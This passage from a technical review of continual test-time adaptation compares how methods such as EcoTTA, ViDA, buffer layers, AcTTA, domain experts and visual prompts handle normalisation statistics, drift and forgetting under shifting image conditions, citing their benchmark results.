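The TinyTL result needs some caution because Song and colleagues do not say whether their version updated the backbone's biases. If it did, some of the damage may be in the pretrained network. They also do not say how they handled the frozen backbones' normalisation statistics. All three systems probably used refreshed statistics, because AuxAdapt's 44.0% is close to the 44.5% from refreshing the statistics alone. Rep-Net is the better test of freezing, and its error still rose by 10.6 points.

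AuxAdapt held up best, and Song and colleagues credit its frozen original network. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Rep-Net has one too. AuxAdapt also had the smallest gain to lose, since even with resets it improved on refreshed statistics by only half a point.

AuxAdapt's loss is another likely reason. The loss trains the smaller network's own output to match the combined decision. In the two-class example, let b be the smaller network's entire output. The network then gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−b)), and the average push on b is 0.6 minus that probability. The push reaches zero at b = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is too small to change any prediction. The same frozen model with the same added parameter is therefore stable under this loss, although it collapses under entropy minimisation.

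AuxAdapt's loss also fails when the class mix is skewed enough. If class A made up 75% of the inputs, b would move toward 1.10. Once b passed 1, class B would disappear from the pseudo-labels and b would grow without limit. A camera on a motorway could easily record a more skewed mix.

### Fixed weights do not make a fixed function

A network with batch normalisation can change its behaviour with no trainable parts at all. Substituting the formula for x̂ into the layer's output shows that the layer multiplies its input by γ/√(σ² + ε) and then adds β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). New values for the mean μ and variance σ² therefore alter the layer just as new values for γ and β would. A full description of the system needs a third term for the statistics in use:

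f(x; θ₀, φ_t, s_t)

In the earlier example, fog lowered a channel's mean from 2 to 0.5 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. Once the layer has switched to the fog statistics, that channel of a clear image reaches the next layer with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, instead of 0 and 1.

Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, measured how much damage this does. They trained networks on a sequence of labelled domains, such as one corruption after another. After each domain, the network received an unlabelled stream from the next one, which they call a preview, and adapted to it with one of 20 test-time methods. They then tested it on every domain so far, using the statistics it had estimated during the preview. The most relevant measure here is the change in accuracy on the latest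 labelled domain between just before and just after the preview. No labelled training happens in between, so the adaptation causes the entire change.

With ResNets, adapting raised accuracy on the new domain from 30.4% to 56.4% but lowered it by 27.5 points on the domain the network had just learned. The 27.5-point drop is the median over up to 18 methods on each benchmark, averaged over six benchmarks. When the training procedure kept 200 old images to rehearse, the drop was 25.2 points.

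The researchers then sorted the test images so that each batch came from a single domain, and normalised each batch with its own statistics. The loss shrank to 0.6 points, or 2.6 with rehearsal.

The fall from 27.5 points to 0.6 slightly overstates the effect, because the larger figure covers many methods, most of which also train weights, while the smaller one covers only Tent and ROID. A driving test in the same study isolates the statistics better. Li Combeau and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network with batch normalisation, on Cityscapes, then adapted it to 500 foggy images from ACDC, one at a time.

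| Adaptation to fog | Weights it changes | Statistics | Cityscapes afterwards (% mIoU) | Fog afterwards (% mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Stored | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| Refreshed statistics only | None | Re-estimated | 62.8 | 54.2 |
| Tent | γ and β | Re-estimated | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| CoTTA | All | Stored | 74.6 | 64.0 |

Refreshing the normalization statistics changed no weights, yet source-domain performance fell by 11.7 points. Tent, which also trains γ and β, lost only 0.7 points more. CoTTA trained every weight but kept the stored statistics, and it lost nothing. If forgetting came only from overwriting weights, CoTTA would have lost the most and refreshing the statistics the least. However, CoTTA was tested for only 500 steps, which gave its slow-moving teacher little time to drift.

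Smaller weight updates did not help much either. Li Combeau and colleagues divided Tent's learning rate by 50 and tested it without rehearsal on their version of CIFAR-100-C. Average accuracy over old and new domains rose from 42.0% to 43.8%, still below the 48.6% of a network that never adapted.

The statistics do more damage when the domains look more different. On corrupted versions of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the median loss reached 64.7 points. The median loss was zero in a test where each new domain showed different kinds of object within the same 20 broad classes, because this kind of change in content barely alters the statistics.

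Keeping the stored statistics protects accuracy on the old domain but can leave the network no better than guessing on a new one. After training on three kinds of noise from ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with stored statistics classified only 0.1% of images with defocus blur correctly. Adapting with Tent or ROID raised that to 28.5% on average but cut accuracy on the three noise corruptions from 42.5% to 0.1%, so no single set of statistics worked for both the blurred and the noisy images.

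Layer normalisation avoids the problem because it stores no statistics that domains have to share. On a vision transformer, the largest median loss on any benchmark was 2.2 points. But layer normalisation does not prevent drift in φ, which can change a transformer's predictions just as the bias changed the two-class model's.

### Giving each image the right statistics

Li Combeau and colleagues propose a remedy called DOSE, which chooses the statistics separately for each image. It summarises every domain by the averages and spreads of its pixel values and of some early features, which it computes with a frozen copy of the network's first block. For a new image, it estimates the probability λ that the image comes from the preview domain. Each batch-normalisation layer then computes two outputs, one with the preview's statistics and adapted γ and β, and one with the values from labelled training,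 and mixes them:

output = λ · (preview version) + (1 − λ) · (trained version)

DOSE reduced the accuracy loss on the latest domain from 27.5 points to 0.5, while accuracy on the new domain was 55.1%, compared with 56.4% without DOSE. Choosing a single version came within 0.1 points of mixing versions, so the benefit comes mainly from matching each image to its domain.

Tent's weight updates seem to have caused little extra damage that DOSE could repair. Averaged over the six benchmarks without rehearsal, adding DOSE improved overall accuracy by 14.4 points for the method that only refreshes statistics and by 14.2 points for Tent. If the weight updates had caused much more repairable damage, Tent's gain should have been clearly larger.

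DOSE depends on information that is not normally available in continual test-time adaptation. It must be told when each new domain begins, and it is designed for previews that contain only images from that domain. The domains must also look different. DOSE identified the correct domain for 97% of the Imagenette images, but for only 27% of images when the domains differed in content, where chance was 25%.

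DOSE's saved statistics can also go out of date. They describe the features that the network computed when it finished learning a domain, and later labelled training changes those features. In the driving test, restoring outdated statistics lowered CoTTA's average score from 54.8% to 53.0%. A frozen backbone would remove this problem if, as in AuxAdapt, the added parts did not change its internal features. Statistics saved for clear weather would then still fit clear images after any number of updates.

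## Adapters and side networks on a frozen backbone

TinyTL and Rep-Net drifted on long streams because nothing constrained their added modules. Song and colleagues ran those tests to compare other designs with their own, EcoTTA, which freezes the backbone and penalises its modules when their outputs move too far from the backbone's. On the CIFAR-100-C stream, TinyTL's error nearly doubled without resets, while EcoTTA's was 39.5% with resets and 39.2% without.

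### EcoTTA's modules and penalty

Most of the preparation happens before deployment:

1. Divide the encoder (the network without its first convolution and its classifier) into K consecutive parts, usually four or five.
2. Attach a small module to each part. A convolution block runs alongside the part on the same input and adds its result to the part's output. An extra batch-normalisation layer rescales the features. (The main text of the paper places this layer before the frozen part, and the appendix places it after.)
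3. Train the modules on labelled source data with the original network frozen, for ten passes through the data on CIFAR and three on ImageNet.

The early parts are shorter than the later ones, so more of the modules act on simple features such as edges and textures. With a WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-100-C, this gave 36.4% error, compared with 38.5% when the later parts were shorter.

After deployment, only the modules learn. Their loss is

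L = 1[H(p) < H₀] · H(p) + λ Σ_k ‖x̃_k − x_k‖₁

The first term minimises entropy only on fairly confident predictions, those with entropy below a threshold H₀. This threshold is 0.4 ln C for C classes, or 40% of the highest possible entropy. In the second term, x_k is the output of the k-th frozen part, and x̃_k is that output after the module changes it. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by λ, which is 0.5 for classification. Squaring the differences instead worked about as well.

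This penalty limits how much the modules change the features, but only for the images now arriving. If those images are foggy, nothing directly limits what the modules would do to a clear image. The pseudocode computes the penalty while passing each image through the adapted network, so a later frozen part seems to receive features that earlier modules have already altered. If so, the penalty keeps each module's output close to that of its own frozen part, but small changes could still add up from one part to the next.

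### Why freezing saves memory

EcoTTA saves memory as TinyTL does, by not having to store the inputs of frozen layers. For a layer that computes f_{i+1} = f_i W + b, backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients from the output backwards, uses two formulas:

∂L/∂f_i = (∂L/∂f_{i+1}) Wᵀ

∂L/∂W = f_iᵀ (∂L/∂f_{i+1})

Backpropagation through a linear layer with weights W and input f_i computes two gradients. The first is passed to earlier layers and depends on W but not on f_i. The second is used to update W and requires f_i, so a frozen layer, which skips this gradient, doesn't need f_i for the backward pass.

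The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to memory use. Tent trains very few parameters, but they are in every normalisation layer, and the device has to store an input for each of those layers. EcoTTA adds four modules that increase the parameter count of a ResNet-50 by 11.8%, but uses a third of Tent's memory.

The table shows average error on the CIFAR-100-C stream, without resets, and the memory needed for parameters and stored inputs.

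| Method | WideResNet-40 error | Memory | ResNet-50 error | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed statistics only | 41.1% | 11 MB | 44.5% | 91 MB |
| Tent | 38.3% | 188 MB | 45.9% | 926 MB |
| CoTTA | 38.1% | 409 MB | 40.2% | 2,064 MB |
| EATA | 37.1% | 188 MB | 39.9% | 926 MB |
| EcoTTA, K = 4 | 36.4% | 80 MB | 39.5% | 296 MB |
| EcoTTA, K = 5 | 36.3% | 92 MB | 39.3% | 498 MB |

The memory savings are much larger than the accuracy gains. EcoTTA is also far faster than CoTTA. On the ResNet-50, the whole stream took 4 minutes 41 seconds with EcoTTA, 4 minutes 2 seconds with Tent and more than 38 minutes with CoTTA.

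Some of EcoTTA's accuracy comes from its warm-up, which Tent and CoTTA don't have. During the warm-up, Song and colleagues trained the modules on source images with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. On CIFAR-10-C with a WideResNet-28, leaving out these changes raised EcoTTA's error from 16.9% to 17.8%, above CoTTA's 17.0%. The amount of source data matters less. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, error on CIFAR-100-C was 36.6%, 0.3 points higher than with all of them.

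EcoTTA's frozen backbone appears to recompute its normalisation statistics from each batch. With one image per batch, EcoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 99.0%, almost the same as from recomputing the statistics alone, so neither the frozen weights nor the penalty helped. Blending stored and new statistics reduced the error to 51.8%.

### Removing the penalty

To test for forgetting, Song and colleagues measured clean error after each corruption, with updates switched off. Tent's clean error climbed steadily, while EcoTTA's stayed level. In their 100-round test, EcoTTA's error remained stable with the penalty but eventually rose steeply when the penalty's weight, λ, was set to zero, even though the backbone was still frozen.

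Song and colleagues measured this in a shorter test, where they kept EcoTTA's architecture and entropy loss but replaced the penalty with other common ways of making training more stable.

| In place of the penalty | Error in round 1 (%) | Error in round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EcoTTA's own penalty | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Distillation (matching another model's predictions) | 39.8 | 40.4 |
| Label smoothing (training on softened pseudo-labels) | 38.4 | 41.1 |
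| Temperature scaling (rescaling the scores) | 37.4 | 96.1 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 41.0 | 96.3 |

In the last two rows, a system with a frozen backbone gets almost every image wrong after ten rounds. Tent, which trains the backbone's affine parameters, reached 99.0% error in the same test. Freezing the backbone hardly changed the error here, while the choice of penalty changed it by about 60 points.

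Distillation, presumably from the frozen network's predictions, also prevented collapse, but it left the error only slightly below the 41.1% obtained by refreshing the statistics alone. EcoTTA's penalty avoids most of this loss of accuracy at its usual strength. At λ = 10, however, the first-round error was 39.6%, so a strong enough penalty also suppresses most of the adaptation.

Song and colleagues found the same effect with a more conventional adapter, a small convolution added after each block of the network. When they trained it without a penalty, the error on CIFAR-100-C was 73.3%, higher than the unadapted network's 69.7%. Adding EcoTTA's penalty cut the error to 42.5%.

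Freezing keeps the penalty's memory use low. The frozen parts supply x_k during normal processing, so the device doesn't have to store a second copy of the network, which CoTTA requires. In the driving test with artificial weather, Song and colleagues gave EcoTTA a consistency loss like CoTTA's. Both methods scored 56.7% mIoU in the first round. After ten rounds, EcoTTA scored 56.9% and CoTTA still scored 56.7%, but CoTTA used seven times as much memory. Tent with the same loss fell from 56.5% to 36.5%. CoTTA updates all its weights and remained stable on this test, so the main advantage of freezing here was lower memory use.

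### ViDA's two kinds of adapter

EcoTTA limits its modules with a penalty. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ViDA*, rely partly on the shape of the adapter instead. They attach two adapters to layers of the pretrained model. Each adapter multiplies the layer's input f by one matrix and then by another, with nothing nonlinear in between, and the system adds the results to the layer's original output f_o:

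output = f_o + λ_h B_h A_h f + λ_l B_l A_l f

The subscripts stand for high-rank and low-rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary, and the width of the adapter's middle step limits its rank. The low-rank adapter has a middle width of 1, so it can only add multiples of one fixed direction to the features. The high-rank adapter has a middle width of 128. This is still a bottleneck in ViT-Base, the transformer in the main experiments, whose layers are 768 wide, although Liu and colleagues describe the high-rank adapter as at least as wide as the layer.

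Liu and colleagues describe training the adapters, and the pretrained weights are presumably frozen. Because the adapters are linear, one can merge them into the layer afterwards by replacing its weights W with W + λ_h B_h A_h + λ_l B_l A_l. The merged layer computes exactly what the separate parts did, so training the adapters effectively changes the pretrained weights within a limited set of directions.

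### Weighting the adapters by uncertainty

The values λ_h and λ_l depend on how uncertain the model is about an image. The teacher copy of the model processes the image m times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and produces a list of class probabilities p_i. With μ as the average of these lists, the uncertainty is

U = √((1/m) Σ_i ‖p_i − μ‖²)

If the uncertainty U is at least 0.2, the high-rank adapter's weight is λ_h = 1 + U and the low-rank adapter's weight is λ_l = 1 − U. Below 0.2, the signs are reversed. Suppose two passes give a two-class image probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.6, 0.4) and U is about 0.28, so λ_h is 1.28 and λ_l is 0.72. At the threshold, a tiny rise in U makes λ_h jump from about 0.8 to 1.2.

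The idea is that an unfamiliar image needs a larger correction specific to the current conditions, while the model can handle a familiar one using what all conditions have in common. The adapters then learn through a consistency update, as in CoTTA.

On the ImageNet-C stream, the unadapted ViT-Base had 55.8% error. The high-rank adapter alone reduced this to 50.7% and the low-rank adapter alone to 51.2%. Together they reached 45.6% without the uncertainty weighting and 43.4% with it. Reversing the weighting raised the error to 46.3%, which suggests that the direction of the weighting matters, not just the fact that the weights vary.

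### Does low rank prevent drift?

Liu and colleagues repeated the 15 corruptions ten times. The high-rank adapter alone did well for the first three rounds, but its error clearly rose in rounds five to ten. The low-rank adapter stayed stable, and the combination of the two kept improving. They call the rise catastrophic forgetting, but the term "error accumulation" fits better because the error grew on recurring conditions, rather than appearing as a loss of clean accuracy.

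According to ViDA, the low-rank adapter learns what the conditions share and the high-rank adapter learns what is specific to each. As evidence, the paper shows that features from the low-rank version differ less from one corruption to the next. A simpler explanation is that an adapter with so little freedom changes the model less, and the paper itself reports that the low-rank adapter underfits. Even an adapter that controls a single direction could make a class disappear under a bad enough loss, much as one trainable number did in the two-class example. ViDA's slow teacher and its learning rate, only 0.0000005 on ImageNet-C, also limit how much the model changes.

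On the real driving conditions of ACDC, ViDA scored 61.1%, 62.2% and 62.3% mIoU in the first three rounds, then stayed stable up to the tenth. When Liu and colleagues raised CoTTA's learning rate to match ViDA's, CoTTA improved for three rounds and then declined. CoTTA's usually stable scores on this benchmark therefore depend on its low learning rate as well as its safeguards.

ViDA needs little preparation. Liu and colleagues usually train the adapters briefly before deployment, but adapters with random starting values scored 60.5% in the first round of ACDC, compared with 61.1% for those trained on source data. Adapters trained on ImageNet, which is not the source dataset here, scored highest, at 61.4%.

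### Dropping the source warm-up

EcoTTA's warm-up is an obstacle for anyone who has only the finished network. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2025) adds small convolutions that start with random values and learn only after deployment. The same researchers later developed AcTTA, which makes a network's activation functions trainable. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues) creates a separate adapter for each condition the system detects. The table compares these designs with the two older ones.

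| Method | Frozen | Trained after deployment | Source data beforehand | What else limits drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoTTA | Pretrained weights; statistics apparently refreshed | Normalisation and convolution modules | Required | Penalty on feature changes; entropy filter |
| ViDA | Presumably the pretrained weights | High-rank and low-rank adapters | Optional | Slow teacher; limited rank |
| Buffer layers | Pretrained weights; statistics refreshed | Small convolutions, mostly near the input | None | Placement; otherwise depends on the chosen loss |
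| AcTTA, convolutional networks | Pretrained weights; statistics probably refreshed | Activation centres and slopes | None | Few parameters; only half the depth |
| AcTTA, transformers | Pretrained weights except γ and β | Activation centres and slopes, γ and β | None | Only half the depth |
| Domain-specific experts | Presumably the pretrained weights | One shared expert module and one per condition | Not stated | Separate parameters for each condition; entropy filter |

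None of the newer designs includes a penalty like EcoTTA's, so they rely more on freezing the backbone and on where the trainable parts are placed.

### Buffer layers

A buffer layer applies a 1 × 1 convolution and a 3 × 3 convolution to the features, scales the results by a learned coefficient, and adds them to the original features. The coefficient usually starts small, so the network at first behaves almost as it did before the layer was added. The layers can learn from any loss. Kim and colleagues tested them using methods that normally train γ and β, but trained the buffers instead.

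The best evidence for freezing comes from their test on CIFAR-10-W, a collection of images from the web and from image generators. The table shows error rates for adaptation with Tent's loss. Without adaptation, the network's error rate was 77.3%.

| Parameters trained with Tent's loss | Batches of 2 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ and β | 89.3% | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Buffer layers only | 64.1% | 41.6% | 30.3% |
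| Buffer layers, γ and β | 88.0% | 83.7% | 57.6% |

Unfreezing γ and β with the buffers still in place brought back nearly all the damage. The batch statistics were equally unreliable in every row, so they can't explain the difference. The learning rate was also the same, but the same rate changes the network's output by different amounts depending on which parameters are updated, so a lower rate might have protected γ and β as well.

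To measure forgetting, Kim and colleagues tested the adapted networks on clean source images during the CIFAR-10-W stream. Training the buffers preserved source accuracy much better than training γ and β. Their main test computed normalisation statistics from the clean images, so the difference comes from the trained parameters.

They attribute this to the buffer's position beside the backbone, which they say lets source images bypass the adapted path. But their published procedure adds the buffer's output for every image, including source images, so source accuracy depends on the buffer having little effect on them.

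### Where buffer layers fail

The same paper's results on recurring updates are more mixed than its heading "Buffer Never Forget!" suggests. Kim and colleagues ran six methods through the CIFAR-100-C corruptions without resets. DeYO and CMF also normally train γ and β.

| Average error on CIFAR-100-C (%) | Training γ and β | Training buffer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| DeYO | 97.8 | 96.3 |
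| CMF | 96.7 | 49.6 |
| EATA | 87.4 | 53.0 |
| SAR | 65.8 | 52.1 |
| ROID | 51.6 | 50.6 |

The buffers helped with every method and brought CMF and EATA down from very high error. But every entry still counts as collapse by Press and colleagues' definition, because the unadapted network gets only about 46% of these images wrong. With DeYO's loss, the buffer version had 64.9% error on the first corruption and 98.2% on the second, and it never recovered. The appendix gives a batch size of 16 for this test, but the errors are much closer to those the paper reports elsewhere for batches of 4. Batches that small would explain why even the better methods did poorly, but not DeYO's sudden jump, which looks like drift in the buffers.

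The buffers worked well on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes instead of 100. Training them with Tent gave an error of 29.2%, compared with 86.9% for training γ and β and 43.5% for the unadapted network.

Error also depends heavily on where the buffers are placed. In a test with Tent's loss and batches of 128, error on CIFAR-100-C was 32.3% with buffers in the early part of the network and 75.2% with buffers in the last part. Kim and colleagues suggest that early buffers work better because corruptions mainly change simple visual features. Another likely reason is that a module near the output can directly shift all predictions towards one class, as the bias did in the two-class example, while an early module has to act through many frozen layers.

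### AcTTA's trainable activations

An activation function is the simple nonlinear step between a network's layers. The most common one, ReLU, passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. If fog lowers a feature's values, ReLU may cut off useful information, and no gradient flows through the part it has cut. Kim and colleagues replace the original activation φ with

g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ_neg + (λ_pos − λ_neg) σ(β(x − c))](x − c)

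The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply it rises (β here is not the shift in a normalisation layer). The centre c moves the point where the activation switches on. The two λ values add slope on either side of that point, so gradients can pass through the negative side too. At deployment, c and both λ values start at zero, which makes g identical to φ.

In many image networks the activation directly follows a normalisation layer, so x = γx̂ + β, where β now means the layer's shift. Then φ(x − c) equals φ(γx̂ + β − c), and a trainable c for each channel acts like the extra shift v in the earlier example of Tent on a frozen backbone. On CIFAR-10-C, training only c gave 17.5% error, while Tent, which trains γ and β, gave 18.5%. Changing β could produce the same effect as c, so the improvement must come from differences in training, including AcTTA's much higher learning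 rate. Training the slopes as well, which allows changes that γ and β cannot make, lowered the error to 17.0%.

AcTTA tolerates a large learning rate better than Tent. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16 on CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error was 94.4% and AcTTA's was 39.0%, although both used the same entropy loss.

AcTTA also did well in the continual test on CIFAR-100-C in which Tent's clean error rose to 48.4%. Its online error averaged 34.9%, six points lower than Tent's. Its clean error was 28.4% after the first corruption, fell as low as 24.8% after the seventh and was 28.3% after the last. For most of the stream, the adapted network was better on clean images than one that had only refreshed its statistics. However, clean error rose by 2.7 points during the last corruption, JPEG compression, and might have kept rising in a longer stream.

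As with buffer layers, adding trainable parts near the output increased error. On CIFAR-100-C, making the first half of the activations trainable gave 34.1% error, and making all of them trainable gave 45.0%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, making a quarter of them trainable gave 51.4% error, and making all of them trainable gave 65.8%, worse than the unadapted model's 62.1%. The best depth differed between networks, and an operator without labels has no direct way to find it.

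Training only the activations gave that transformer an error of 55.3%, and training γ and β as well lowered it to 52.4%. Kim and colleagues therefore train γ and β in transformers, so the transformer version of AcTTA does not have a frozen backbone.

### A separate expert for each condition

In all these designs, the same trainable parameters serve every condition, so learning about one can overwrite what they learned about another. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each condition its own parameters. Their system adds two outputs to a layer's features Z:

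Z_out = Z + λ Y_shared + (1 − λ) Y_domain

Y_shared comes from a module that learns throughout the stream, and Y_domain from the module for the current condition. Each module consists of a small group of low-rank adapters, which the paper calls experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes.

The system has to recognise conditions from the images alone. It converts each image to greyscale and uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns of light and dark from fine detail. It keeps only the strengths of the coarsest patterns, which tend to reflect weather or image style more than the objects shown. For every condition so far, it stores the mean and spread of these values. It assigns each new batch to the condition with the nearest mean, measured relative to the spread. If the nearest mean is too far away, it creates a new module. The system trains the modules by minimising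 the entropy of its confident predictions, much as in EcoTTA but without its penalty.

On ImageNet-C, the system detected seven conditions among the 15 corruptions and had 40.2% error. Giving it the exact start of each corruption and using 15 modules reduced the error only to 39.7%. Sending images to modules at random raised the error to 46.6%. Separating images by condition therefore helps only when the routing is reasonably accurate, but the conditions don't have to match the official list of corruptions.

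To test memory of earlier conditions, Zhao and colleagues cycled a vision transformer three times through four sets of ImageNet-style images: new photographs, photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, sketches, and artistic renderings. The table gives the mean of the four errors in each round. (The averages printed in the paper differ from these, most of all for ViDA in the later rounds, where they are higher.)

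| Mean error (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| CoTTA | 51.8 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| ViDA | 47.1 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Domain-specific experts | 46.6 | 44.3 | 43.4 |

ViDA was nearly as good as the experts at first but worse than no adaptation by the third round. Most of its decline was on sketches, where its error rose from 51.5% to 67.9%, compared with 58.4% for the source model. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw steady improvement when they repeated ImageNet-C and ACDC. The shifts here are larger, and a competing group ran the test, perhaps with settings that suited ViDA less well. Even so, ViDA's low-rank adapter and slow teacher did not prevent drift in every setting.

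Separate parameters seem to account for much of the experts' advantage. On this stream, the paper reports 49.7% error with only the shared module, 46.3% with only the condition-specific modules, and 44.5% with both. On ImageNet-C, where no condition returns, the shared module alone did almost as well, with 43.1% error against 41.3% for the condition-specific modules alone and 40.2% for both.

The number of modules, and the memory they need, grows with the number of conditions. Three rounds is also a short test compared with EcoTTA's 100. Routing protects a module only from updates made under other conditions. If the conditions never change, every image goes to the same module, and no penalty limits how much that module changes.

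## Prompts, stored examples and output corrections

An adapter changes the features inside a network. Other methods leave the whole network unchanged and modify only the image it receives, the tokens a transformer processes or the probabilities it outputs. Because the backbone is frozen, what these methods can forget depends on what they keep from one batch to the next.

### Two patches on every image

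Gan, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Decorate the Newcomers*, add two small patches of trainable values, called visual domain prompts, to every image x:

x_p = x + ω + ψ

ω is meant to learn what is specific to the current conditions, and ψ what all conditions share. On ImageNet-C, patches 30 pixels wide in random positions worked best, though changing the size shifted results by only a point or two. Each patch covers less than 2% of the area of an image 224 pixels wide.

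The patches are trained with a consistency update like CoTTA's, except that the student and teacher are copies of the patches rather than of the whole network. The teacher predicts from an altered version of the image. Patches trained on one batch are used on the next.

A penalty also holds the shared patch ψ close to its earlier values:

L_ψ = α Σ_i Λ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Λ_i = Σ_ν η_i^ν / ((δ_i^ν)² + 0.01)

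Here θ_i is a trainable value and θ*_i is what it was at the end of the previous condition. For each earlier condition ν, η estimates how much the value helped to lower the loss, and δ is how far it moved. If two values each have η = 0.02, but one moved by 0.1 and the other by 0.5, their Λ values are 1.0 and 0.08, so the penalty on changing the first is about 13 times stronger. The first value had the same estimated effect on the loss with a smaller move, so further changes to it are riskier.

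The system updates θ* and Λ when the model's confidence rises by more than 0.25 from one batch to the next. As written, this rule would not trigger an update when a car drives into fog, because fog lowers confidence. The code may instead use the absolute change in confidence.

### Does changing the input bypass forgetting?

Gan and colleagues write that moving adaptation to the input "enables us to bypass the catastrophic forgetting and error accumulation problems". But they add their penalty "to avoid catastrophic forgetting by limiting domain-sensitive parameters from over-adaptation". Both statements can be true only if the first is about the network's weights and the second is about the patches, which are still subject to forgetting.

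The paper's experiments don't show how much the penalty matters. In a single pass through ImageNet-C, error was 52.4% with only the unpenalised patch, 53.2% with only the penalised patch and 51.5% with both. A penalty against drift should matter more over repeated rounds, but the paper doesn't compare the patches in that setting.

Gan and colleagues did run the full method for three rounds on VLCS, a benchmark made of four photograph collections. They trained a network on one collection, then cycled through the others. When the starting collection was VOC, the average error rose from 40.7% to 41.5% and then 42.6%, although the paper says that its method doesn't forget on this test. CoTTA's error rose much more, from 52.6% to 62.7%. With two other starting collections, the patches' error fell by less than a point. (The columns for individual collections are hard to interpret. One implies that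 the VOC-trained network got 46.5% of VOC images wrong.)

Other prompt methods have drifted further. Liu and colleagues compared two of them over three rounds of ACDC, where the unadapted network scores 56.7% mIoU. Visual domain prompts scored 58.3%, 58.2% and 58.2%. DePT, which trains prompts on pseudo-labels refined with a memory of earlier examples, scored 56.5%, 54.3% and 49.7%.

### The CIFAR-100-C result

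Gan and colleagues report an average error of 16.8% on CIFAR-100-C, about half of CoTTA's 32.5%. On the brightness corruption, the patches' error is 1.8%, compared with 24.7% for CoTTA and 29.5% for the source model.

The brightness figure is very hard to believe. RobustBench, the public model collection that supplied the network, lists the network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images as about 79%, or an error of about 21%. If the brightness figure is right, the patches cut the error on brightened images to less than a tenth of the network's error on clean ones. To do that, they had to correct at least 2,770 of 10,000 predictions, without labels, in the 100 updates that the brightness images allow.

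Adaptation can improve clean accuracy slightly, as AcTTA did for part of its stream, but not on this scale. Liu and colleagues tested a vision transformer whose average error on CIFAR-100-C was 11 points lower before adaptation, and even it got 11.8% of the brightness images wrong. The patches' CIFAR-10-C results raise the same doubt, because the error on brightness is 1.5% while the network's clean error is about 5%.

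The paper also gives the CIFAR-100-C average as 16.8% in one table and 16.3% in another. It describes the preparation as training "the source model" for three passes through the source data, so it is unclear whether the network itself changed before the test. An evaluation error or a different network could explain the result, but the paper doesn't include enough information to check either explanation.

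Later papers report much smaller benefits:

| Test and network | Reported by | Source model error | CoTTA error | Visual domain prompts error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | Gan and colleagues | 46.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | Maharana and colleagues | 46.5% | 30.5% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-Base | Liu and colleagues | 35.4% | 34.8% | 35.0% or 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | Gan and colleagues | 43.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
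| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-Base | Liu and colleagues | 28.2% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Gan and colleagues | 82.4% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | Liu and colleagues | 55.8% | 54.8% | 50.0% |

The survey by Maharana and colleagues takes its results from original papers and benchmark studies, so its 28.5% may not be a new measurement. The survey doesn't explain why this figure differs from the one in the original paper. Its figure for Tent on the same test, 34.2%, is also far from the 60.9% that Wang and colleagues measured.

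Liu and colleagues give two averages for CIFAR-100-C, 35.0% in a summary and 32.0% in a detailed table. Some values in the detailed row may be shifted by one column. The row lists 7.5% for brightness, 11.7% for contrast and 32.0% in the next column. CoTTA has 11.7% for brightness and 31.7% for contrast.

Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2024), in *DPCore*, who are not the AuxAdapt group, tested the patches on streams where conditions return at irregular intervals and last for varying lengths of time. On CIFAR-10-C, the patches had 25.0% error, compared with 28.2% for the source model. On CIFAR-100-C they did worse than the source model. (For the usual order of corruptions, the paper's figures for the patches on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are identical to Liu and colleagues', so they don't provide separate confirmation.)

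The transformer results, which are safer to rely on, suggest that the patches help by about four to six points on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C and by little or nothing on CIFAR-100-C. The transformer experiments did not test the original ResNeXt-29 result, and that result should not count as evidence that prompts solve forgetting.

### DPCore keeps a set of prompts

A vision transformer cuts an image into pieces and turns each piece into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers in ViT-Base. DPCore inserts eight trainable tokens among them. It trains these tokens to bring the batch's feature statistics closer to those of the source data:

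d = ‖μ_S − μ_t(p)‖ + ‖σ_S − σ_t(p)‖

Here μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the source features, which Zhang and colleagues compute from 300 unlabelled source images before deployment. μ_t(p) and σ_t(p) are the same statistics for the current batch with prompt p. This loss needs no pseudo-labels, so it avoids training on wrong ones. But a batch of mostly cars also has unusual feature statistics, and training may adjust the prompt to correct for them as if they came from a domain shift such as bad weather.

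A prompt that helps under one condition can increase error under another. Zhang and colleagues trained a prompt on Gaussian noise and tested it on other corruptions. On shot noise it gave 40.4% error, almost as low as the 39.9% from a prompt trained on shot noise. But on low-contrast images it raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%.

DPCore therefore stores several prompts, each with the feature statistics of the images it was trained on. For each new batch, it works as follows:

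1. Run the batch without a prompt and compare its statistics with the stored ones.
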